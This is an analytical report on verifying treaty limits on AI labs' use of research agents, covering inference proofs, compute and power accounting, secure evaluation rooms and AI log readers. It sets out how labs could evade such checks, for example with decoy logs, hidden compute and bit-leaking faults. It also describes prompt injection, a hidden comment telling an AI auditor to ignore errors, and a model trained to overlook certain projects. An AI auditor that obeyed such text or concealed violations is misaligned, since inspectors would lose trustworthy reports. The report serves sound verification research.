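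Some methods compare the model's internal calculations instead of its words. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) compress part of these calculations into a short fingerprint, which a checker can compare with its own. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit weights from two tokens with their version, but they point out that a fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. A lab could let a forbidden model do the work, feed the result through an approved model and log fingerprints that pass the check. Checking the token choices against a seed closes this loophole, because the forbidden model would have had to choose almost exactly the words that the approved model would choose with that seed. The seed should follow an agreed rule, so that the lab can't try thousands and log the one that fits best.

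### Proving the output without the weights

Reruns take little computing, since even 1.2 million a day would repeat only 0.007% of the lab's requests. The obstacle is secrecy. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that these methods work only when the checker has the weights, the full text and the seed. A lab could bring all three into a secure evaluation room on its own site, but it would then be putting the weights, its most valuable file, on a computer meant to give information to a rival.

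A zero-knowledge proof could let inspectors check a log entry without seeing the model's weights. This kind of cryptographic proof shows that a statement is true but reveals nothing else about the data behind it. Here the statement would be "the model with this commitment produced this output from this input".

Until recently, such proofs were too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. A model makes roughly one pass per token it writes, so proving a 2,000-token answer at that rate would take more than 18 days.

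On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster prototype it built with researchers at several universities and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs partly as a possible tool for verifying limits on the pace of AI development. FlashProve works in three stages.

The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, then proves for each request that those weights produced the output. According to *Sable* (2026), which describes a competing system, FlashProve replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so that rounding can't cause disagreements. The provider writes out the calculation as a very large set of numbers that must satisfy certain equations. It encodes these numbers so that a single false one would change a large part of the encoded data, and commits to the result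 with Merkle trees. The checker then confirms that the equations hold at a few random places, and random masking keeps those places from revealing the weights. Because the encoding spreads every error, this small sample is enough to make undetected cheating practically impossible.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The figures below come from Razzaq (2026), *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

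| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for every 16 million or so requests |
| Proving speed on one Nvidia H100 chip | About 110 tokens per second in batches of 24 requests, 17 for a single request |
| Chip time compared with ordinary running | 70 to 95 times as much |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
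| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |

FlashProve can prove a single 1,000-token request in about a minute. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for the same number of tokens, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

Song, citing FlashProve's technical report, puts the overhead at 71 to 93 times, compared with prefill, the fast single pass in which a model reads text. Models write more slowly than they read, so the overhead should be lower when compared with writing the same text.

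An overhead of 70 times would make it impractical to prove every request, but a spot check needs far fewer proofs. If each request had 1,024 tokens, one or two H100s could prove a daily sample of 10,700 requests. A daily sample of 1.2 million requests might expose 42 agents in a day. The lab would need only about 130 H100s to prove that sample, and the inspectors would need about 290 processor threads to check the proofs. Those proofs would take up 22 terabytes a day, which is inconvenient but manageable.

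### Where the proofs fall short

Agents need much longer requests than FlashProve allows. The agent in the earlier 100-step example reads 1,000 tokens at its first step, so it would pass the 1,024-token limit as it wrote its first output. At its last step, it would read 100,000. A startup called Attestable announced a competing system in August with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. That would cover roughly the first 15 steps.

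Another problem is that labs don't normally run the whole-number version of their models. Song objects that its output diverges from the normal version's in long texts and when two tokens are nearly tied. When that happens, an honest lab would have no valid proof for what its model wrote. Inspectors therefore couldn't treat a missing proof as evidence of cheating, and a dishonest lab could blame its missing proofs on the same mismatch. A lab could avoid the problem by running the whole-number version for all its internal work, but it would have to be willing to change its software for inspections.

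Song's alternative leaves the lab's software unchanged and checks random pieces of the original calculation, allowing for rounding within each piece. If a share σ of the calculation is bad and the checker examines k pieces, the chance of finding a bad piece is 1 − (1 − σ)^k, the same formula as for log entries. Under the default tolerance, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation in every answer and still pass. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and proving takes about 6.6 times as much work.

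Song needs as many as 315 samples because the provider's own commitment determines which pieces the checker sees. A cheating provider could keep making new commitments until the sample missed the bad pieces, and the design is meant to withstand an astronomical number of such attempts. Inspectors who supply the random numbers themselves need fewer samples. Song's prototype is also far from ready for a large lab, since it took 450 seconds to prove an answer from a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

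Other designs save effort by giving up some secrecy. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues put the steps of a calculation into a Merkle tree and open random paths through it. They report that this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds on two small models. *Sable* reproduces a model's output bit for bit, but its proofs leak a little information, and about 20,000 of them would be enough to expose secret weights. At 10,700 proofs a day, a lab would reach that number in under two days.

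Both sides would also have to trust the code. Anthropic used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound and doesn't leak secrets. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't guarantee that its paper, the Lean version and the running code match. The inspectors could protect themselves by writing their own checking program. The lab has more to fear from a mistake in the proving program, which handles the weights and hasn't been formally verified.

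A more basic problem is that Anthropic designed FlashProve for customers, who already have the prompt and the reply. The proof hides the weights but not the text. Song's system also hides information such as system prompts and the model's private reasoning, but checking still requires the request and the visible response. An AI lab's requests and responses may contain the research it most wants to protect, so inspectors would still need a secure evaluation room to check the proofs, though the weights could stay outside it.

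### What a correct output leaves open

To check compliance with some rules, such as a list of approved models, inspectors only need to know which model ran. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organization FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable with current methods. Spot checks can also confirm the token counts in the entries they cover, which helps inspectors check compliance with a cap on inference.

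But a lab can pass all of these checks with a decoy. It could have an approved model answer invented customer questions and log those conversations in place of the real work. The model would have written the logged text, so a rerun would match and a proof would be valid. Song acknowledges that a proof shows that the provider has a valid calculation but doesn't show which chip did what. Decoys do use as much computing as honest work, and if there are taps on the network, the conversations also have to cross the monitored links. The secret research would then need extra chips and would be missing from the log.

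A lab doesn't need decoys to hide the purpose of its model use. Suppose inspectors draw the 3 March entry and find that the approved model wrote the logged text and that the number of tokens is right. Neither finding confirms the logged purpose. An agent might write the same code for a program that sorts messages by topic, whether the program is for a help desk or for the system that selects training data for the next model. To find out which, a person or an AI model that both sides accept would have to read the transcript and see where the code went.

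## Checking that nothing is missing

Suppose the 42 agents improving the next model's training algorithm never appear in the log. Inspectors could check random entries for a year and find every one true, because they can only check work that was logged. Checking more entries wouldn't improve their chance of finding the missing work. A lab that wanted to hide work would therefore do better to leave it out of the log than to mislabel it.

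A log is complete if no relevant activity is missing from it, and inspectors can check this only with evidence from outside the log. Baker and colleagues distinguish unlogged work on machines a lab has declared from work on machines it never declared. Because a lab might do a little of each, they suggest setting the limit for each at half the forbidden amount.

### Adding up the computing time

For declared machines, inspectors can use the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart proposed for training limits:

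1. Count the site's accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models, and multiply by the hours in the period.
2. Add up the operations that all the logged work required.
3. Estimate how long the accelerators needed to perform them.
4. Subtract this from the total and examine the hours that remain.

For step 2, a standard rule of thumb is that a model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) uses this rule. If a model uses 100 billion parameters, each token takes about 200 billion operations. The rule undercounts work on very long texts, which agents often read.

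Step 3 is harder because inspectors have to assume a utilization, which is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that it achieves in practice. A chip with a top speed of 1,000 trillion operations per second would process 2,000 tokens per second with this model at 40% utilization, and 2,500 at 50%. If the inspectors assume 40% and the lab's engineers secretly reach 50%, the lab finishes its logged work in 80% of the expected time. It can then use the other fifth of its capacity for something else, and the logged work will still appear to account for all of it.

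Baker and colleagues would have inspectors assume high chip utilization, so that a lab gains nothing by exceeding that figure. But if inspectors assume 50% and an honest lab reaches only 40%, a fifth of its capacity will look unexplained. The lab may have a good reason for its lower utilization, since answering customers quickly can mean using chips less efficiently. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such a lab technical help, but this would teach a rival to get more out of its chips.

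They also describe a subtler trick. Suppose one server can do 100 units of task A or 200 of task B in an hour, and another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The lab logs 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, so both appear fully occupied. In fact it ran B on the first and A on the second, doing 200 units of each and leaving half of them unlogged. To prevent this, inspectors would have to make the lab assign each task to the machines that suit it.

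### A site with 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators, and inspectors calculate that the log accounts for 93% of the accelerators' time, give or take 3 percentage points. Between 4% and 10% of the time is then unexplained, which is equivalent to 4,000 to 10,000 accelerators. If each could run ten agents at once, 40,000 to 100,000 agents could be running without appearing in the log.

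Ten agents per accelerator is an assumption, and the real number depends on the model, the chip and how long agents spend waiting for other programs. At two per accelerator, there would be room for 8,000 to 20,000 agents, still far more than the 3,100 that the lab with 1,000 researchers ran during working hours. At ten per accelerator, those 3,100 agents would need only 310 accelerators, or 0.31% of the site, and the 42 secret agents would need five.

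Even if the measurements had no error, 7,000 accelerators would still be unexplained. Many of them are probably broken, waiting for work or restarting after a crash, but the lab would have to show this.

Measuring for longer may not help either. If the 3-point error were random and independent from day to day, it would average out to about half a point over 30 days. But an error caused by a wrong assumption about utilization would be the same every day, so it wouldn't shrink.

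### Measurements from outside the log

Inspectors can compare the log with several other quantities, each of which has its own weakness.

| Quantity | What inspectors compare | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator count | Chips on site with chips in the log | Broken and idle chips; a manufacturer that understates its chips' speed |
| Power | Energy used with energy the logged work should need | Energy per operation varies widely |
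| Network traffic | Data crossing the site boundary with logged inputs and outputs | Important results can be tiny, or never leave the site |
| Memory | Space on a chip with what its declared work needs | Disks and hidden memory; the test covers only one moment |
| Cloud invoices | Billed accelerator-hours with logged ones | Customers also pay for reserved chips that sit idle |
| Code changes | New code with logged agent sessions and staff work | A one-line change may represent weeks of research |

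Counting the chips is the simplest check. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, doing the count and installing cameras to make sure no chips leave. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors should test the chips' top speed themselves, because a manufacturer from the inspected country might be helping the lab.

If a lab rents its chips, inspectors can also check its log against the cloud company's bill. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an audit of the bill itself, in which the cloud company would add up each customer's jobs and check the total against the accelerator-hours it billed.

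### How much a power meter can rule out

Researchers have measured error most carefully for power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, could do without using a suspicious amount of energy. That depends on the energy per operation, which the lab can manipulate. For example, multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying varied numbers, because fewer transistors switch. For the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, they measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. A lab could do its declared work at the low end of this range and use the energy it saved for hidden work.

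In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work could use 8-bit arithmetic, which runs up to twice as fast. This is a theoretical ceiling, but Kimpson and colleagues did hide work equal to 0.41 of a chip's capacity in practice, without raising the chip's total energy use.

Further checks and assumptions lower the ceiling:

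| What inspectors know or assume, cumulatively | Hidden work not ruled out, as a share of one chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| The meter reading and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The chip's clock speed, and the energy used when they rerun the declared work | 0.34 |
| That hidden work costs as much energy as the language-model calculations tested | 0.071 |
| That the chip was in use throughout, so its background power use was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

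Inspectors have no deployable way to check the clock speed independently, and without such a check the ceiling stays at about 1 even if they rerun the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and give no figure for a whole site. But if all 100,000 accelerators had the lowest margin, 0.059, a lab could hide as much work as 5,900 accelerators can do, which is at least as large as the gap the meter was meant to narrow.

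Power readings seem better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a chip and trained a model to recognize permitted work. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter can detect the regular rhythm of training hidden among inference, usually within a day, although varying the amount of work in each step weakens the method.

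In Kimpson's experiment, however, inference was permitted work. Research agents use inference, so a detector like this would probably not flag them. It might catch the small training runs that agents launch to test their ideas, but not the agents that write the code or analyze the results.

### Traffic, batches and memory

Network taps can show inspectors that a site is sending out more data than its log explains. Taps at the site's boundary are meant to stop the lab from getting the results of hidden work out, but they don't directly prevent the work itself, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The taps are a serious obstacle if the result is a new model, whose weights may fill terabytes, but a much weaker one if it is a better training algorithm, which may fit in a few lines of code. The lab could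 also use the algorithm on the same site without sending it out.

Unlogged work sometimes affects the results of logged work processed with it. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and batch size affects the rounding differences that complicate reruns. If the log lists four requests but the server processed a fifth in the same batch, an exact rerun of the four may give slightly different numbers. This is a partial exception to the rule that a sample cannot reveal missing work.

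In Cankaya's experiments, some neighboring batch sizes gave identical results, and the differences disappeared for inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek's V4 models use software that gives the same result for every batch size, which would remove the trace. An agreement could require labs to use software that preserves the trace, but inspectors would still have nothing to rerun if a batch contained only unlogged requests.

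Memory checks instead leave no room for a hidden model. Inspectors could fill most of a chip's memory with random data and ask for parts of it back without warning. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tests a version of this with 60 gigabytes of data on an Nvidia H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. The chip's response time indicates whether the data are in its own fast memory or in the server's slower memory. If they are in the server's memory, something else may be taking up space on the chip. The test suits chips that the lab says are idle, since a busy chip needs its memory for its declared work.

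For busy machines, the lab could stop work and erase everything on them. Inspectors would check that nothing remained, and the lab would then reload only declared files. samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, a post on Amodo's blog, estimates that this takes about 24 hours for one of Nvidia's GB200 systems, mainly because disks are slow to write. Leaving out the disks would cut the time to about 43 minutes for each compute tray, but inspectors would have to keep disks out of the racks or check them separately. A daily 43-minute wipe would take up 3% of a site's computing time.

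A wipe must also erase almost all of a rack's memory. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates the method "maybe impractical" because reliably removing saved versions of a model means erasing more than 99.99% of the memory. Research notes need far less space than a model, so they could survive even a 99.99% wipe. If a rack held 100 terabytes, the 0.01% left would be 10 gigabytes, enough for millions of pages of text. Cankaya's overall system design treats regular memory checks as an optional addition to network taps.

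### Looking for unexplained results

Inspectors could look for hidden work by checking whether the log accounts for its products. If 10,000 lines of training code changed overnight and the log shows no agent session or human work on them, the log is incomplete. OpenAI warns that the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because its relationship to research progress is uncertain. That matters less for a completeness check, because inspectors only need to find out where each change came from. A lab could still evade this check by having an engineer copy in an unlogged agent's discovery and claim credit for it.

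*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also lists testing a lab's models for gains in ability that its declared research can't explain. This could reveal secret research done anywhere, including on undeclared machines. But researchers often can't say exactly why a model improved, and a lab could keep its best model away from the testers.

### Narrowing the gap

The lab can do much to narrow the gap by recording why each accelerator was idle. If its records show that 5,000 of the 7,000 unexplained accelerators were switched off, under repair or holding the inspectors' random data, inspectors could confirm this with meters, visits and memory checks.

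They could also reduce the 3-point error by timing a sample of logged jobs on identical chips instead of assuming a utilization. The lab would have to hand over the software it really uses, since a deliberately slow version would make the logged work seem to need more time than it did. If the timings cut the error to 1 point, the accounts would look like this:

| Stage | Unexplained accelerators | Room for agents, at ten each |
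|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 4,000 to 10,000 | 40,000 to 100,000 |
| After the lab accounts for 5,000 idle accelerators | 0 to 5,000 | 0 to 50,000 |
| After timed reruns cut the error to 1 point | 1,000 to 3,000 | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The last range is much narrower, but it still leaves room for several times the 3,100 agents in the example lab. To rule out an unlogged program of that size, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.31% of the site's time. The margin of error that Baker and colleagues expect from taps and sensors also grows more dangerous as models become more efficient, because the same spare accelerators can do more work.

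*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as the split between training and inference, can't protect against covert AI development, and calls for evidence about each piece of work. Capacity accounting could still expose a lab that secretly gave a third of its site's capacity to research agents, but detecting a small team of agents would require other evidence.

### When computing power moves

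A site's total computing use can stay almost the same while its work changes substantially. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted a model called Astra to more secure computing environments after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

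These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the allocation before the restriction and that the total fell by only about 2%. An inspector who saw only the total would hardly have noticed that more than half of the Astra-class work had stopped.

If a treaty forced a lab to stop some of its research agents, the lab would have a strong reason to use the chips for something else. Inspectors should therefore compare the log before and after a restriction. Suppose the restricted work uses 15,000 fewer accelerators afterwards and other logged work uses 5,000 more. The lab should be able to show what happened to the remaining 10,000, even if it always had some idle capacity.

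OpenAI's figures cover only certain reinforcement-learning work, so some of the missing 2% may have gone to uses it didn't analyze. The starting point was also unusual because most of the Astra-class computing between 20 July and 6 August went to testing new safety and security measures.

### Machines that nobody declared

An unlisted data center doesn't appear in any of these accounts. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips, while many small data centers can work together as one. Inspectors would start from factory production records and follow the chips through each sale. Baker and colleagues propose checking where randomly chosen chips are and who owns them, until the chips are destroyed. They expect chips sold before the tracking began to be difficult to track.

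Even good records would leave many chips unaccounted for. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data center chips in 2023, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. If inspectors lost track of 1% of them, the missing 40,000 chips could run 400,000 AI agents, at ten agents per chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an analysis of chip tracking and inspections, considers only specialized AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics chips could also be used to break an agreement.

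The main reports are less confident about searching from a distance. Scher and Thiergart warn that secret data centers may be hard to detect, and Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests the same clues as Wasil and colleagues, energy use and heat, but research agents need relatively little power. At an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, 4,000 accelerators running 40,000 agents would use 6 megawatts, so the site could be mistaken for an ordinary factory.

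Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s. Yet about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used less computing power than that. Researchers would still need more chips to test which ideas work at a larger scale, which would make their work easier to detect. For secret projects, Scher gives the highest priority to whistleblowers, followed by intelligence gathering.

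## Giving inspectors access without giving away secrets

Someone has to read the 3 March transcript to learn what the session was for, but the lab won't want a rival to see it. Researchers have proposed three solutions. Under whole-lab inspection, foreign inspectors read the records. In a secure evaluation room, isolated computers at the lab's site process the records and release only an agreed answer. With periodic aggregates, the lab sends totals every month or quarter, and inspectors spot-check the underlying data.

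| Form of access | What inspectors see | What could leak | How soon | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-lab inspection | Messages, work logs, code, records of computing use, staff at work | Research ideas, product plans, private messages, customer data | Soon after an agreement, since it needs no new technology | What agents were doing and who asked for it |
| Secure evaluation room | A verdict on each record they challenge | A few bits per challenge, or far more if the room is badly built | Months at best, since the design is still a draft | Whether a particular record is genuine and breaks a rule |
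| Periodic aggregates | Totals, such as tokens per model per month | The pace and timing of research | Almost at once, from data that labs already collect | Whether declared use stays under a cap |

### Whole-lab inspection

The inspectors in AI Frontiers' proposal would work inside offices and data centers. They could read company messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, and they could also question employees and examine machines. The commentary compares their view to that of a company's chief information security officer, but the inspectors could not operate anything.

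Starting from the 3 March entry, an inspector could open the transcript, find the code the agent changed, look up the message in which an engineer asked for the work, and ask the engineer about it. To hide a mislabeled session, a lab would have to falsify all of these records and coach the engineer. None of the methods in the earlier sections checks the purpose of work so directly. Inspectors might also learn about work that was never logged, though a careful team wouldn't discuss a secret project on the company's chat system.

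But wide access doesn't guarantee that inspectors will notice deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of confidence that an audit of an AI company could provide. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. They were writing about private auditors, who wouldn't have a government's backing. A rival state would still want the highest level, and AI Frontiers expects to reach something close to it with existing methods.

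### If rivals can steal the secrets anyway

AI Frontiers accepts that inspectors would learn trade secrets, but argues that the loss would be small because labs' secrets leak anyway. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and describe their breakthroughs on company chat. Even if a lab stopped this, a foreign state could bribe or coerce its staff, break into its network or hide spyware in the hardware it buys. A country that raced ahead would leak its methods, and its rival would catch up.

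This argument has a problem. If China could read an American lab's messages at will, it would already know roughly how many agents the lab ran and would hardly need inspectors. But if theft is slow, patchy and risky, inspectors would learn a great deal that spies don't, and the loss of secrecy would be large. AI Frontiers could reply that stolen records make poor evidence, because a state can't cite them without exposing its source and may suspect that the other side planted them. That is a good reason to want open inspections, but it doesn't show that they would reveal little new.

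How much a lab would lose by giving inspectors access depends on the kind of secret. Weights are probably the easiest to protect, since inspectors can read logs without being given the weights, and copying terabytes takes time and leaves traces. (IFP separately wants US agencies to agree on security guidelines for weights and try them out in a government facility.) Research ideas are much harder to protect. An inspector who reads that one change to the training method cuts the computing power needed by a third can remember it and tell their government, which will still know it if the agreement collapses.

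Inspection can also expose the secrets of staff and customers. Messages and keystrokes can reveal an employee's illness, debts or relatives abroad. AI Frontiers warns that states may coerce insiders, and private messages would show those states whom to approach. Scher observes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people. The parties could open the agents' transcripts and keep staff messages closed, but inspectors would then lose much of the cross-checking that makes whole-lab inspection attractive.

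Military work is another problem. When the AI Frontiers proposal appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that inspectors would never see classified sites and that national security agencies would resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology. Someone replied by suggesting that inspectors keep track of chips so that no hidden site could have many of them, and that any refusal of access be punished, if necessary by sabotage. The reply cited nuclear enrichment plants, which states have gone as far as destroying. These measures might deter a government from building a large classified data center. But a small team of AI agents needs only a handful of accelerators, and sabotaging a site because its owner refused an inspection could start the kind of conflict that inspections are supposed to prevent.

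The side that is ahead also has more to lose from transparency. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that total transparency would nearly wipe out the companies' intellectual property and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Its author, who works at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and has reviewed internal data at Anthropic, expects a more limited system built on outside auditors. IFP wants the United States to extend its lead and also to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Doing both would be hard if verification meant opening American labs to China.

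Companies already have ways of limiting what auditors learn. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists tiered access, "clean rooms" and limits on how long and how fast an auditor can read. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. But a court can enforce such an agreement against an accounting firm far more easily than against a foreign intelligence service.

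Whole-lab inspection therefore looks more plausible between a government and its own labs than between rivals. An alarming enough crisis could change that, and AI Frontiers expects the political will to come from some shock.

### One challenge in a secure evaluation room

A secure evaluation room is meant to give inspectors an answer without showing them the records. Cankaya's design, which includes the network taps described earlier, puts three small groups of computers in the room. The lab trusts one of these clusters, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the last. Each has different hardware and software, so that one flaw is unlikely to affect all three. A challenge to the 3 March session would go like this:

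1. The inspectors send in the hashes of the stretch of traffic they want to check. The link carries light in one direction only, and the lab monitors it to confirm that nothing travels back.
2. The lab supplies the original traffic, its label and the details needed for a rerun, such as the model's weights, the type of chip and the batch size. Splitters give every cluster the same copy.
3. Each cluster reassembles the traffic, hashes it and compares the result with the tap's hashes and the lab's label.
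4. Each cluster reruns the model's work. A fast AI chip does the calculation, and a much simpler device compares its result with the logged output. The fast chip never receives the logged output, because a sabotaged chip could just copy it.
5. Screening software, which may include an AI model, reads the session and decides whether it broke a rule.
6. The clusters compare verdicts, and an answer leaves the room only if they agree.

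If the session was permitted, the answer might contain only the hashes the inspectors sent in. If it wasn't, the answer could point to the hashes of the suspicious data. The inspectors would then learn that the session was not customer service, without learning how the training algorithm worked.

Both sides can check that only the answer leaves the inspectors' cluster. The lab's own cluster has calculated the same answer, so the lab can use a splitter on the outgoing fiber to compare it with what the inspectors' cluster sends. The answer then passes through the same kind of light-converting equipment and second splitter as the taps' hashes, to guard against hidden signals and changes by the lab.

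The lab fails a challenge if it can't supply the traffic or if the traffic doesn't match its hashes. The result is inconclusive if the rerun gives a different output or the clusters disagree. In those cases the lab may have lied about the work or the details, but a technical fault could also be the cause, so people have to investigate.

A deliberate disagreement can leak information. Suppose someone has programmed the inspectors' cluster to give a wrong verdict whenever the training code contains a certain setting. The disagreement prevents an answer from coming out, and the inspectors learn one bit about the code. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before treating them as suspicious. The number should be very small, since Cankaya warns that leaking even fewer than ten bits could matter when a room handles weights and training data. The room may need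 only three racks of servers, which are far easier to guard than a whole data center.

The parties also have to decide how many rooms to build. If every site has its own room, secret data never leave the building, but there are more rooms that could leak. Fewer, shared rooms would be easier to guard, but labs would have to send their secret data off-site. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center, which would be a shared room.

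Arms-control researchers have built simpler versions. A system called CIVET analyzes radiation from a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passes. The task is much harder for an evaluation room, which has to run complex programs on text and rerun large models. Cankaya still lists basic engineering questions as open, including how to supply the room with power securely.

### How much a yes or no gives away

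*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) tested a related system in which an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A filter blocks anything else, including explanations. Rowstron's system relies on confidential computing, which Cankaya's design avoids, but the same limits on answers would work in Cankaya's room.

Even these answers can leak a secret if there are enough of them. A questioner could ask whether the first bit of an encryption key is 1, then ask about the second, and so on. Rowstron therefore limits the number of questions. A choice among four answers carries at most two bits, so

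maximum leak = number of questions × 2 bits

A 40-question session can leak at most 80 bits. A model with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits, so copying it this way would take 20 billion sessions. But four sessions could in theory reveal a 256-bit key, so the limit should cover a year rather than a single session, and the lab should keep its keys out of the files.

The number of bits an inspector learns is a poor measure of their value. "Does the new model's training code use this method?" has a one-bit answer that could save a competitor months of experiments. In Rowstron's system, the questioner writes new questions during the questioning. Under a treaty, it would be safer to agree on the questions in advance and tie each one to a rule. One question could be whether a session changed the training code of an unreleased model.

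### Periodic totals

Monthly totals give away much less, and a lab could start sending them almost immediately. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for precedents in the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. Countries give the agency confidential inventories of their nuclear material, and some voluntarily report more, or more often, than they must. Krawec suggests that AI developers could likewise publish summaries of their computing use, and that data centers could file confidential lists of their hardware. The paper rates the summaries as moderately feasible and the hardware lists as much less so, because no international body has the power to demand those lists.

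How often the lab reports matters because its use of agents could grow quickly. If that use kept doubling every month, it would grow eightfold between quarterly reports and about 4,000-fold between annual ones. But very frequent or detailed totals would reveal more about the lab's research. A daily count of tokens for each type of task could show a competitor when a major training run started and whether it ran into trouble.

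The weakness is that the lab calculates the totals itself. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that several existing rules rely on developers' own reports, and that such reports don't replace outside verification. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, data centers would declare what their chips were doing, and verification could include rerunning some of that work.

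A spot check could follow the same pattern. Suppose a lab reports 30 billion output tokens for March. The inspectors pick one day at random, and the lab opens that day's branch of its Merkle tree. This shows the day's total and proves that it is part of the monthly figure. The inspectors then pick some of that day's entries, and the evaluation room compares them with the traffic. The inspectors learn a monthly total, one daily total and a few verdicts. For a ban on autonomous research, the verdicts would provide nearly all the useful evidence.

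The three forms of access can therefore support one another. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, likewise treats human oversight, technical proofs and monitoring infrastructure as complementary. It calls for more research, testing and talks with officials before anyone settles on an arrangement.

### AI systems that read the logs

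People can read only a tiny part of a lab's transcripts. The 100-step session in an earlier example contains about 100,000 tokens of text, counting repeated text only once. At 300 tokens a minute, a person would need more than five and a half hours to read it. Reading a daily sample of 72 such sessions would take 50 people working full time. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could use the company's own agents, or outside AI systems that they trust, to search for possible violations.

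In Rowstron's prototype, the party under inspection chooses the outside model that serves as the reader. A lab under a treaty could train its model to overlook certain projects, so inspectors would be unwise to rely on it. Inspectors could bring their own model instead, and the narrow answers would limit what it could reveal. But the lab might fear false accusations, and the inspectors' country might not want to put its best model in a rival's building.

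An open-weight model would be a reasonable compromise, because both sides could download it and test it on sessions whose purpose they already knew, including disguised violations. All three clusters would have to run the same model, since different models would often disagree about borderline cases, which would block the answer. If each side wanted a different model, every cluster could run both in turn.

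The lab can also try to trick the auditor with prompt injection, such as a hidden comment in a file telling any AI system that reads it to ignore errors. Rowstron concedes that there is no practical way to keep such text from the auditor, which has to read the files to judge them. Instead, the auditor and the lab both sign a chain of hashes covering every file the auditor reads, so the lab can't later deny having supplied the text. But Rowstron encrypts the full record with the lab's key, so the trick might be discovered only if somebody forced the lab to decrypt it. A treaty should let inspectors have that record examined again inside the room.

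Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, asking whether the code had five properties that the papers described. The system could distinguish a paper's own code from another project's. That is encouraging, but the researchers who wrote the code weren't trying to hide anything.

Readers raise false alarms partly because they lack information. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) warns that an automated inspector needs complete and current information. Suppose an agent changes some training code after a manager approves the work in a chat message. A reader that has the agent's transcript but not the chat would report unapproved research. Out-of-date information can cause missed violations as well as false alarms. A reader with last week's list of approved models would flag permitted use of a model added since then and miss forbidden use of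 a model removed since then. Scher adds that inspectors need to know that the right review takes place every time it should.

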